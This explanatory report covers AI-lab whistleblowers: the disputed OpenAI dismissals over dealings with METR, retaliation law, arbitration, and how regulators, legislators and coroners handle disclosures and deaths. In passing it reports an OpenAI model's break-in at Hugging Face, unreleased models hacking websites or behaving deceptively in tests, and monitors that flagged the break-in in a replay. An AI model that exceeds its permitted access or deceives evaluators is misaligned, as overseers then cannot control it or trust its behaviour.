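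Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy because Altman had recently called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. The charge is partly fair, since a company that praises openness and then fires the employee who dealt with its auditor should expect people to ask why. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't authorise each employee to decide what to give them, and a company that makes this promise can still discipline someone who sends evaluators confidential files from a personal phone.

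Giving the lab complete control is also risky, because an evaluator who hears only what executives approve may miss important evidence. The researchers say they fear OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Even if it doesn't, the next employee who acts as METR's contact may answer every question through a lawyer.

Bullock's objection to legal protection is strongest when an employee chooses the recipient herself, because an outside group may have no duty to keep a secret and no power to correct the problem. It is weaker when the lab appointed the evaluator and both signed a confidentiality agreement. Legislators could protect good-faith answers to such an evaluator's questions without protecting every conversation with a safety nonprofit. Labs could reduce the uncertainty now by telling staff in writing what they may share,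 on which apps, and whom to ask when unsure.

### Why timing proves little

OpenAI dismissed the three about a month after METR published its report on the break-in and about a month after The Information's story about Astra. The timing would fit either retaliation for METR's report or dismissal after a leak investigation that took up September. Koch and his co-authors point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators, but that date does not seem to favour either explanation.

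Safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job. If one of them sends her managers a warning every month, a dismissal on any date will fall within a month of a warning, whether or not the company retaliated. A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal is stronger evidence of retaliation for an accountant who has complained once in ten years.

Courts are also cautious about treating timing as evidence of retaliation. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee argued that her employer had transferred her because she sued it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the employer had been considering the transfer before it learned of the lawsuit. The Court added that the transfer came 20 months after an earlier complaint, a gap that by itself suggested no connection.

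Even when California's 90-day presumption of retaliation applies, the company can rebut it. The dates of the company's internal actions are then more informative than the gap between the report and the dismissal. If OpenAI had opened its investigation before a researcher raised a concern, that would support the company, whereas managers starting to look for violations the day after he raised it would support the researcher.

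### Three other disputed dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Information reported that the company had also fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it wasn't clear what either man had leaked. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautioned that the details that emerged that June came from Aschenbrenner himself.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members and received a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or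 2028. By his account, the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

OpenAI says Aschenbrenner's security concerns did not lead to his departure. If a witness confirmed his version, he would have strong evidence that his security memo contributed to his dismissal, even if he had also broken the rules on sharing documents. But weak security isn't always illegal, so section 1102.5 might not have protected the memo. The proposed federal AI whistleblower law would cover such security lapses.

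In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether they knew about her objections.

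In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are only one side's allegations, and xAI may dispute them all.

| | Concern raised | Company's stated reason | Employee's reply | Forum | Public result |
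|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Outside auditing and monitorability | Mishandled sensitive information | Talking to METR was his job | Open letter and X | None found |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Monitorability | Mishandled sensitive information | Managers knew, and he removed sensitive details | Open letter and X | None found |
| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | AI safety, in public posts | Mishandled sensitive information; she says she was told it was about email access | Opened an email by mistake and reported it | Open letter and X | None found |
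| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security against spies | Leaking | Shared a document he had edited; blames his memo | Podcast interview | None found |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Sexual content reaching teenagers | Sex discrimination | Denies it | Press statement | None found |
| Former engineer, xAI, 2026 | Safety and bias in Grok | None found | Alleges retaliation for warnings | California state court | None found |

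The five OpenAI cases shouldn't be counted as five findings against the company. Each former employee has given a plausible account, and OpenAI has published little to rebut them. But people who believe their employer treated them unjustly are more likely to speak up than people who accept that they broke a rule, and employers may keep quiet for ordinary legal reasons, such as the privacy of a colleague who complained.

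### Arbitration and settlement

Some of these disputes may end without the public learning who was right. Many American employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a judge and jury. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such contracts, but companies can't use one signed before the dispute to keep a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claim out of court. In 2019, Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate.

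In arbitration, journalists can't attend the hearing, and there is usually no public file of emails and testimony. The decision rarely sets a precedent for later cases. In a 2011 study of American Arbitration Association cases, Alexander Colvin found that employees won about 21% of those decided after a hearing. He found higher success rates in court trials, but trials and arbitration may involve different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show that moving the same case to court would double its chances.

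California requires arbitration companies that handle employment disputes in the state to publish basic data, including the employer's name, which side won and how much the arbitrator awarded. A reader could learn that an employee had won $300,000 from a lab, but not whether she had warned about a dangerous model or complained about her bonus.

A settlement can reveal even less, because the lab pays without admitting fault and the employee typically drops her claim and agrees not to discuss the terms. She may settle because she needs the money before a trial several years away, and the lab may settle to keep its executives from having to testify. California bars settlements that hide the facts of harassment and discrimination claims that employees have filed, but that rule doesn't cover an ordinary retaliation claim over an AI safety report.

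### How often do whistleblowers win?

No agency publishes a success rate for retaliation claims by AI employees. The closest official figures come from OSHA, which investigates them under more than 20 federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees who rely only on SB 53 or section 1102.5 don't go through OSHA, so the figures are at best a rough guide to their chances.

The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that employees won 13 of 361 OSHA decisions (3.6%) and 6 of 93 decisions (6.5%) when they took their cases to the Labor Department's judges. Many lost on legal points, such as missing the filing deadline or working for a company the act didn't cover, before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated.

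Employees succeed more often when settlements are counted along with OSHA's findings. The Government Accountability Office found that about 21% of OSHA whistleblower cases closed in fiscal year 2007 ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlement. These figures are old, but OSHA's later annual data follow the same general pattern, with few findings for employees, many more settlements, and even more dismissals.

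A low rate of formal wins doesn't mean that most complaints are false, because companies have a reason to settle the strongest cases, which leaves weaker ones for OSHA to decide. Some employees also withdraw their complaints or move them to federal court, which Sarbanes-Oxley allows if the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days. A settlement doesn't prove retaliation either, since paying a former employee $50,000 may cost a company less than winning the case.

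From 2027, California's AI law, SB 53, requires the state's attorney general to produce an annual, anonymised report on the disclosures that covered employees have made to the office. The report doesn't have to count how many of those employees later lost their jobs.

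## What do regulators and legislators do with a disclosure?

Agencies that receive a disclosure can usually force a company to hand over documents, but they work in secret and may take years. Legislators respond faster and in public, but most can only ask questions. Since 2024, insiders' warnings about OpenAI and Anthropic have led to hearings, bills and many letters, but as of early December 2026 none seems to have led to a penalty against either company.

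### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In mid-2024, insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They followed it on July 1 with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public because the whistleblowers gave a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office shared it with the Associated Press.

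They objected that the agreements forbade criticism, with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that the agreements were themselves confidential and made employees give up the awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers. Any of these terms could break the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency.

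The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to collect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell its staff about their rights. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that they urged the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately. Approval matters because SEC staff can ask a company for documents at any time but need a formal order to issue subpoenas.

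Senators soon wrote to OpenAI. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schatz, Brian Schatz and four colleagues noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. Grassley (2024) wrote on August 1, after his staff had twice asked the company for records. He gave OpenAI two weeks to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Any requests from employees would suggest that they thought they needed permission.

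Grassley also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. The Press Herald (2024) reported that a company spokesperson had said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but that the launch was stressful for its teams. In his three questions, Grassley did not ask for the test records. An insider who had seen them could have told his staff which ones to request.

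As far as the public record shows, the SEC has announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements. It was enforcing the rule at the time, and in September 2024 it settled with seven other companies, for more than $3 million in total, over agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism by then, which may have made a case against it seem less urgent. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act, or it may have closed the matter without announcing it.

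### The September 2024 Senate hearing

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders at a public hearing: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This allegation is unusually specific, and old security reviews and access settings could confirm or refute it. The subcommittee doesn't seem to have published any such records or a finding on whether he was right.

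Hearings usually end this way, because senators hold most of them to inform legislation. This one may have contributed to a bill. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and Schatz both co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May. But Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for a decade and might well have introduced the bill without the hearing.

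### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon posted his concerns on X instead of filing a complaint. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, and said that it and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and that his post had over 115 million views. Giving up the equity removes one possible motive for exaggerating, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

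Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan said that Congress needed to act, according to SiliconANGLE. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. That probably overstates Coxon's influence, because Trahan had introduced her own bill on advanced AI before he resigned, and members of Congress had been writing to OpenAI since early August about its model's break-in at Hugging Face.

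The companies mostly did not dispute his warning. Anthropic's head of alignment science had publicly agreed with much of it, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said within days that AI development needed to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said the same, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

On October 5, Coxon testified before the New York City Council that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) also lists Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as witnesses. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff.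 They told the council they were focused on safety, but could not put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026).

A council can't do much with a disagreement like this. Coxon's central claim is a forecast, so there was no broken rule to punish and no document that could settle it. The council can subpoena companies, but SpaceXAI, which responded to a subpoena, was not expected to send anyone to the hearing. The council's main achievement was a public record, which runs to more than ten hours and 106 speakers in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, also invited other current and former employees to come forward, openly or in confidence. Employees should get legal advice before they do, because a city council isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients.

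### The House letters to OpenAI

On October 29, 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that month. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. One question was whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

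The lawmakers also raised an earlier warning that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so the models could ship on time.

Constantin reported that, on the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This gives the two employees' warning some support, since it suggests that better monitoring could have helped, but it isn't proof because OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what to look for.

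Casar had already asked about the break-in on August 10, when he led dozens of members in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies replied. Casar (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's August 31 response was insufficient because it left out the logs he had asked for, though he acknowledged that it revealed significant security errors. In October the lawmakers added that the response had not mentioned the employees' warnings. Casar couldn't have asked about those warnings in August unless someone had told him or a reporter about them. A company can answer every question legislators ask and still leave out the most damaging fact, and often only an insider can tell them what to ask.

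Neither letter forced OpenAI to answer. Republicans controlled the House, and only its Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). A committee's majority generally decides whether to issue a subpoena. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the 2024 hearing when Democrats held the Senate, but by 2026 he was in the minority and also had to write to Altman for records (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*).

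An insider who wants Congress to obtain documents should therefore consider approaching members of both parties. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the break-in (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). That was only a request too, but a company has more reason to cooperate with a chairman whose party can vote for a subpoena.

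### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. These demands are a kind of subpoena that the FTC can ask a court to enforce. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted records on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

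The FTC could compare a company's marketing materials with its own records. If a lab advertised a model as thoroughly tested but its logs show that nobody ran the cyberattack test, the agency might have a deception case without proving that the model was dangerous.

No public evidence links the investigation to an insider's report. The FTC began it in the summer of 2026 and declined to comment beyond confirming the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi connects it to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Because the investigation began in the summer, neither Coxon's resignation nor OpenAI's October dismissals can have prompted it. A confidential tip could have prompted it, but nobody outside the agency would know.

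OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its stock market listing to investors. Curi suggests in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that this bears out Anthropic's warning to investors that the government would probably keep scrutinising it disproportionately. The evidence for unequal treatment is mixed, since an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them.

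This investigation could affect insiders who have confided in an outside evaluator. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) includes the evaluator METR in its headline, and the FTC plans to send demands to other AI organisations. An evaluator might have to give a researcher's messages to the government. The FTC could then learn of a concern that she never meant to report to it, and no general law on FTC reports would protect her from retaliation.

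### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission opened a whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025, for people who work for or with companies that make AI models. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, handles the reports. Suppose the engineer who noticed the skipped cyberattack test works on a model that her lab sells in Europe.

1. She opens the online form and describes the suspected breach in any official EU language. She can attach documents and doesn't have to give her name.
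2. The tool encrypts her report and gives her a way to log back in to a secure inbox.
3. The office's staff consider whether the report concerns rules that they enforce. A complaint about a lab's unfair dismissals, for example, would belong elsewhere.
4. They can ask her questions through the inbox and post updates on their progress. She can reply without revealing who she is, but if she loses her login details, they may have no way to reach her.
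5. If the report seems credible, the Commission can demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market (The Next Web, 2026). The power to evaluate the model may be the most useful to the engineer, because the Commission could have someone run the missing test.

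The AI Office's reporting tool helps protect a whistleblower's identity but does less to protect her job, because national courts still have to deal with any retaliation. The EU directive's three-month deadline for feedback applies to national authorities, so the updates she gets from the AI Office depend more on its own practice. The Commission doesn't have to publish the reports, and doesn't seem to have said how many it has received.

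### California's two offices

Under SB 53, employees' disclosures go to the Attorney General and companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can subpoena records, but doesn't have to investigate a disclosure or explain a decision not to.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review the companies' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an engineer's report disputing a company's account may go unread.

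Large developers must also regularly send the emergency services office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These could help test a disclosure. If the engineer tells the Attorney General that nobody ran the cyberattack test, but the lab's summary describes the test's results, one of them is wrong. The law lets the two offices share and compare these documents, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but doesn't require them to.

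From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Like the Attorney General's report on disclosures, it will contain only anonymised, combined information. A reader might learn that the state received 12 disclosures in a year, but probably not which labs they concerned or whether anyone confirmed them. With so few frontier labs, more detail could easily identify a company or the employee who made the disclosure.

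### What each body can do

| | Compel documents | Punish the company | Protect the whistleblower | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes, after a formal order | Fines and orders | Keeps her identity secret and can sue over retaliation | Cases it brings, rarely those it closes |
| FTC | Yes | Orders; fines mainly for breaking an order or a specific rule | Confidentiality only | Cases it brings |
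| Congressional committee | Yes, if the majority agrees | No, but it can refer perjury or contempt to prosecutors | Can withhold her name, but can't restore her job | Hearings and reports |
| Individual legislator | No | No | Can withhold her name | Letters and replies |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes | Fines, withdrawal or recall | Anonymous reporting; national courts handle retaliation | No duty to publish reports |
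| California Attorney General | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation | Keeps her report out of public records; she must sue over retaliation herself | Annual anonymised report |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 gives it no subpoena power | No | Keeps her report out of public records | Annual anonymised report |

A whistleblower may need to go to both a regulator and a legislator. The whistleblowers behind the 2024 complaint sent it to the SEC, which could punish OpenAI, and sent the accompanying letter to Grassley, who could publicise it. They stayed anonymous throughout.

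### Why whistleblowers hear nothing

Someone who sends a tip to the SEC gets a submission number and may never hear anything more. The agency received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Staff sort through the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators, who may call the whistleblower for help but generally won't tell her what they have found. An investigation that ends in charges commonly takes about two years. If penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC posts the case on a public list, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. She or her lawyer has to watch the list, because the case may not mention her report.

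Agencies have good reasons for this secrecy. A company that knows what investigators are looking for can prepare its witnesses or destroy evidence. News of an investigation can also damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, particularly one about to sell shares to the public. In AI cases, publishing the details could also reveal a method of attack.

Secrecy also protects the whistleblower. An investigator who asks the lab only for the log of the skipped test may give her away. To avoid this, the investigator may ask for every test log from the past year, though the logs will take much longer to read. Federal law forbids the SEC from revealing information that could reasonably identify a whistleblower, with some exceptions, such as when it must disclose her identity to a defendant in a public case.

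But silence can also mean that a regulator has failed to investigate properly. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008, and the SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints over 16 years and never competently investigated them. For most of the time between his first warning and the collapse, Markopolos couldn't have known whether the SEC was investigating slowly or badly.

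An agency could reduce some of this uncertainty without revealing any evidence by telling a whistleblower within a fixed period whether someone had read her report, and by telling her when it closed the matter. SB 53 requires large labs, but not the Attorney General, to give regular updates, so an engineer in California may hear more from the company she has accused than from the Attorney General's office.

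## How do authorities decide how a person died?

A local medical examiner or coroner, not the agencies that receive disclosures, decides how a whistleblower died. These officials investigate sudden or violent deaths whether or not the person had made accusations. The United States had about 2,000 medical examiner and coroner offices in 2018, and they investigate about 20% of deaths, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body.

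### Cause and manner

The cause of death is the injury or disease that killed the person, and the manner of death is the official classification of the circumstances. One cause can fit several manners. Someone who died of poisoning may have swallowed the poison by mistake, taken it deliberately or been given it by someone else, and the laboratory result could be the same in each case.

American death certificates have included a space for manner of death since 1910. The five usual categories below follow *A Guide For Manner of Death Classification* (Hanzlick, Hunsaker and Davis, 2002), which the National Association of Medical Examiners approved and still lists among its resources.

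- **Natural:** disease or ageing caused the death, entirely or almost entirely.
- **Accident:** an injury or poisoning caused it, with little or no evidence that anyone intended harm.
- **Suicide:** the person died from an intentional act meant to harm or kill themselves.
- **Homicide:** another person's deliberate act, committed to cause fear, harm or death, led to it.
- **Undetermined:** the evidence for one manner is no more compelling than the evidence for another.

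A homicide ruling does not mean the death was a murder. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Manners of Death* gives the example of a homeowner who kills an intruder in fear for his life, which is a homicide but not necessarily a crime. Conversely, a prosecutor can charge a negligent driver with vehicular homicide even if the death certificate lists the death as an "accident".

### Who does what in California

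California counties can have a separate coroner, combine the job with the sheriff's, or replace the coroner with a medical examiner, who must be a physician qualified in pathology (California Legislature, 2016). San Francisco has a medical examiner who doesn't report to the police. In Mono County, the elected sheriff is the coroner, and patrol deputies also serve as deputy coroners.

Only a licensed physician may perform a forensic autopsy in the state. But the coroner decides the manner of death after consulting that physician, according to the law on Counsel Stack, so in some counties a sheriff with no medical training makes the final decision.

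Police investigate whether anyone committed a crime, while the coroner or medical examiner determines the circumstances, manner and cause of death. Their work overlaps at the scene:

1. Police call the coroner's office about any sudden or violent death. Nobody may move the body without the office's permission.
2. The office can seal the premises. If a criminal investigation looks possible and the police ask for time, it must leave the body and evidence alone until they have had a reasonable chance to respond.
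3. An investigator photographs the scene, speaks to relatives and witnesses, and collects the person's medical history.
4. The office decides whether to order an autopsy and laboratory tests. In most cases California law leaves this to its discretion, but a spouse, or a child or parent if there is no spouse, can require a first autopsy by asking in writing and paying for it.
5. If the office finds reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, it must notify the police immediately, under the provisions in Santa Clara County's *California Government Code Section 27491*.
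6. The coroner or a deputy signs the death certificate.

Some other states elect coroners who need no medical degree, and in some places funeral directors do the job. The National Academies heard that a funeral director may hesitate to record a suicide because it could embarrass a client's family or affect their death benefits. Their report also cites surveys in which more than 70% of the medical examiners who responded said they had faced pressure meant to influence their findings. A family's suspicion of police influence is therefore more reasonable in a county where the sheriff signs the death certificate, but suspicion alone doesn't show that a particular ruling is wrong.

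### What each kind of evidence can show

The scene can show whether someone forced a door, whether there was a struggle and if anyone moved objects after the death. It is also the easiest evidence to lose. If the first officers assume the death is a suicide and don't photograph the room properly, nobody can do so after relatives have cleaned it.

An autopsy can reveal injuries, their direction and sometimes their order, as well as diseases the person didn't know about. Marks on the hands or arms may suggest self-defence. But the body rarely shows what the person intended, and Hanzlick and colleagues write that the manner of death depends on circumstances rather than the autopsy.

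Toxicology tests detect drugs, alcohol and poisons. They can show that someone was probably too intoxicated to do what a witness described, but not who supplied the substance. A negative result applies only to the substances the laboratory tested for. Concentrations of some drugs also change after death.

Digital records are often the best evidence of who was nearby and when. Investigators can compare door-entry logs, security footage, phone locations and messages with the estimated time of death, which is usually a range of hours. Footage that shows nobody else entering is strong evidence that nobody did if the camera covers the only entrance, but much weaker evidence if it covers one of three. Police can get a warrant for records that a family can't easily obtain, so if they stop investigating early, some of these records may not be collected.

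In a Montana case described in the National Academies report, a 24-year-old man died in a tribal prison, and the autopsy found no obvious fatal injury. Under the microscope, the medical examiner, Deland Weyrauch, saw signs in the kidneys that muscle had broken down, which can stop the heart. Physical restraint can cause muscle breakdown, and staff had put the man in a restraint chair, so Weyrauch obtained the prison's video. It showed the man sitting calmly. Toxicology pointed to medication taken before his arrest, and according to an ambulance record, he had described a suicide attempt. Weyrauch ruled the death a suicide. He said that without the video he might have reached a different conclusion about both cause and manner. He estimated that only one case in 20 or 30 takes this much work.

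### How certain must a ruling be?

Less certain than a criminal conviction. Hanzlick and colleagues set out rough degrees of certainty, which they offer as guidance and not as binding standards:

| Degree of certainty | Approximate probability | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Below 50% | No manner is more likely than not |
| Reasonable probability | Above 50% | Enough for many rulings |
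| Preponderance of evidence | About 70% or more | Recommended for suicide |
| Clear and convincing | About 90% or more | Sometimes required or recommended for homicide |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Essentially 100% | Seldom needed for a ruling |

Lawyers use "preponderance" differently from the guide. In a civil court it means anything over 50%, so a jury could find that a death was probably a suicide on evidence too weak to certify it as one under the guide. When a suicide ruling would be little more than an informed guess, the guide recommends "accident" or "undetermined" instead.

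A ruling of "undetermined" covers quite different situations. An examiner may have almost no evidence, perhaps because nobody found the body for months, or may have plenty of evidence that supports two different conclusions. An examiner who thinks a death is 75% likely to be a homicide might also choose "undetermined" while waiting for stronger proof. Police would be unwise to stop investigating because of the ruling, and the public would be unwise to read it as an implied accusation of murder.

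### Would another examiner agree?

Experts often agree on how a person died, but research has found substantial disagreement. In *Accidents and undetermined deaths*, eight experts reclassified 1,799 adult deaths from Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of forensic pathologists scored between 0.40 and 0.79, depending on the pair and the country. Psychiatrists scored lower, between 0.26 and 0.55. Two expert coders scored 0.67 on the Norwegian deaths and above 0.9 on the Swedish and Danish ones, which may only mean that they applied the same coding rules.

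An audit in Maryland found more serious problems. David Fowler, the state's former chief medical examiner, had testified for the defence at the trial of the police officer who killed George Floyd, and more than 450 medical experts then signed a letter condemning his opinion. The state commissioned a review of 87 unexpected deaths that occurred during or soon after restraint between 2003 and 2019. Three forensic pathologists independently examined each case after the organisers removed potentially biasing information from the files. Their consensus on the manner of death differed from the original ruling in 44 cases. They unanimously called 36 of those deaths homicides. The medical examiner's office had ruled 29 of the 36 undetermined, five accidental and two natural.

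The Maryland figure shouldn't be applied to suicide rulings in general. The auditors chose deaths in which police or others had restrained the person who died, and much of the disagreement was about whether the restraint had caused the death. In most disputed suicides, the cause of death is clear and the dispute is about whether the person or someone else inflicted the injury.

Criminal Legal News describes a study by the neuroscientist Itiel Dror in which medical examiners received identical autopsy reports, half with a police report suggesting suicide and half with one suggesting homicide. The police report strongly affected their rulings. Examiners are supposed to consider the circumstances of a death, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the police guess wrong early on, the examiner may repeat the guess, and police may then cite the ruling as independent confirmation. One remedy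 is for examiners to record what the physical evidence shows before they read anyone's theory.

None of these studies gives an error rate, because there is usually no independent way to confirm the correct ruling. The National Academies call the accuracy of cause and manner rulings "currently unknown". Law360's *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence* quotes that phrase in arguing that criminal courts shouldn't hear such rulings at all.

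### What a second autopsy can establish

A family that doubts a ruling can hire its own pathologist once the authorities release the body. In California, relatives can also ask the coroner for a second autopsy at their own expense, but the coroner may refuse under *Government Code section 27520* (Public.Law).

A second pathologist can look for injuries that the first one missed, check the first report against the body and take new samples. Some second autopsies have found serious errors. The Autopsy Initiative, which offers them free to families of people who died in custody, had performed 104 by February 2025 and finished reviewing 20. All 20 produced a different cause of death. In three other cases, officials had told families that an autopsy had taken place when it hadn't. These families probably had unusually good reasons to be suspicious, so the results don't show how often ordinary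 autopsies go wrong.

A second autopsy also starts with worse evidence. The first pathologist has already cut the body, removed and dissected the organs, and perhaps washed away traces on the skin. A new mark may have come from the first examination, transport or embalming. The second pathologist therefore depends heavily on the first one's photographs and notes. Aiken and Nashelsky (2023), in *The National Association of Medical Examiners Position Paper*, recommend that only experienced, board-certified forensic pathologists perform second autopsies, that they disclose the limits of their work, and that the first pathologist share all the documentation the law allows.

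A second autopsy isn't necessarily neutral, because whoever commissions it may want a particular answer. A private pathologist who hasn't seen the scene photographs or security footage can say that an injury is unusual for a suicide, but usually can't say that the death was a homicide. "Inconsistent with suicide" is a much stronger claim than "unusual", so it matters which one the pathologist made.

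### Which records can a family get?

Relatives in California can usually get the finished autopsy and toxicology reports and the coroner's account of the investigation. They can also ask for photographs and microscope slides, though state law restricts copying pictures of the body. Coroners' offices eventually discard some blood and tissue samples, so a family considering a challenge should quickly ask the office, in writing, to keep them.

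Police files are harder to get because California exempts investigators' records from its public-records law. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the state's supreme court held that the exemption continues after the investigation ends. In *Dixon v. Superior Court* (2009), an appeals court let a coroner withhold even the autopsy report in a homicide case. According to Fortune (2025), Suchir Balaji's parents sued San Francisco police on January 31, 2025, for the department's full report, and two weeks later the authorities released a joint response and the medical examiner's 13-page report.

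Keeping the findings about a death secret can protect a criminal investigation, since a suspect who knows the exact findings can invent a story to fit them. But secrecy also keeps information from relatives who have done nothing wrong. Los Angeles County's chief medical examiner called it "unfathomable" that the parents of a 14-year-old girl had to wait months to learn how she died, according to the Associated Press's *Los Angeles medical examiner pushes for greater transparency in high-profile deaths* (2026).

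### How a ruling can change

The simplest way to challenge a ruling is to take new evidence to the office that made it. Hanzlick and colleagues write that a certifier can amend the manner of death at any time if new, relevant information emerges. The office can do this in response to a private pathologist's report, but the report can't change the certificate by itself.

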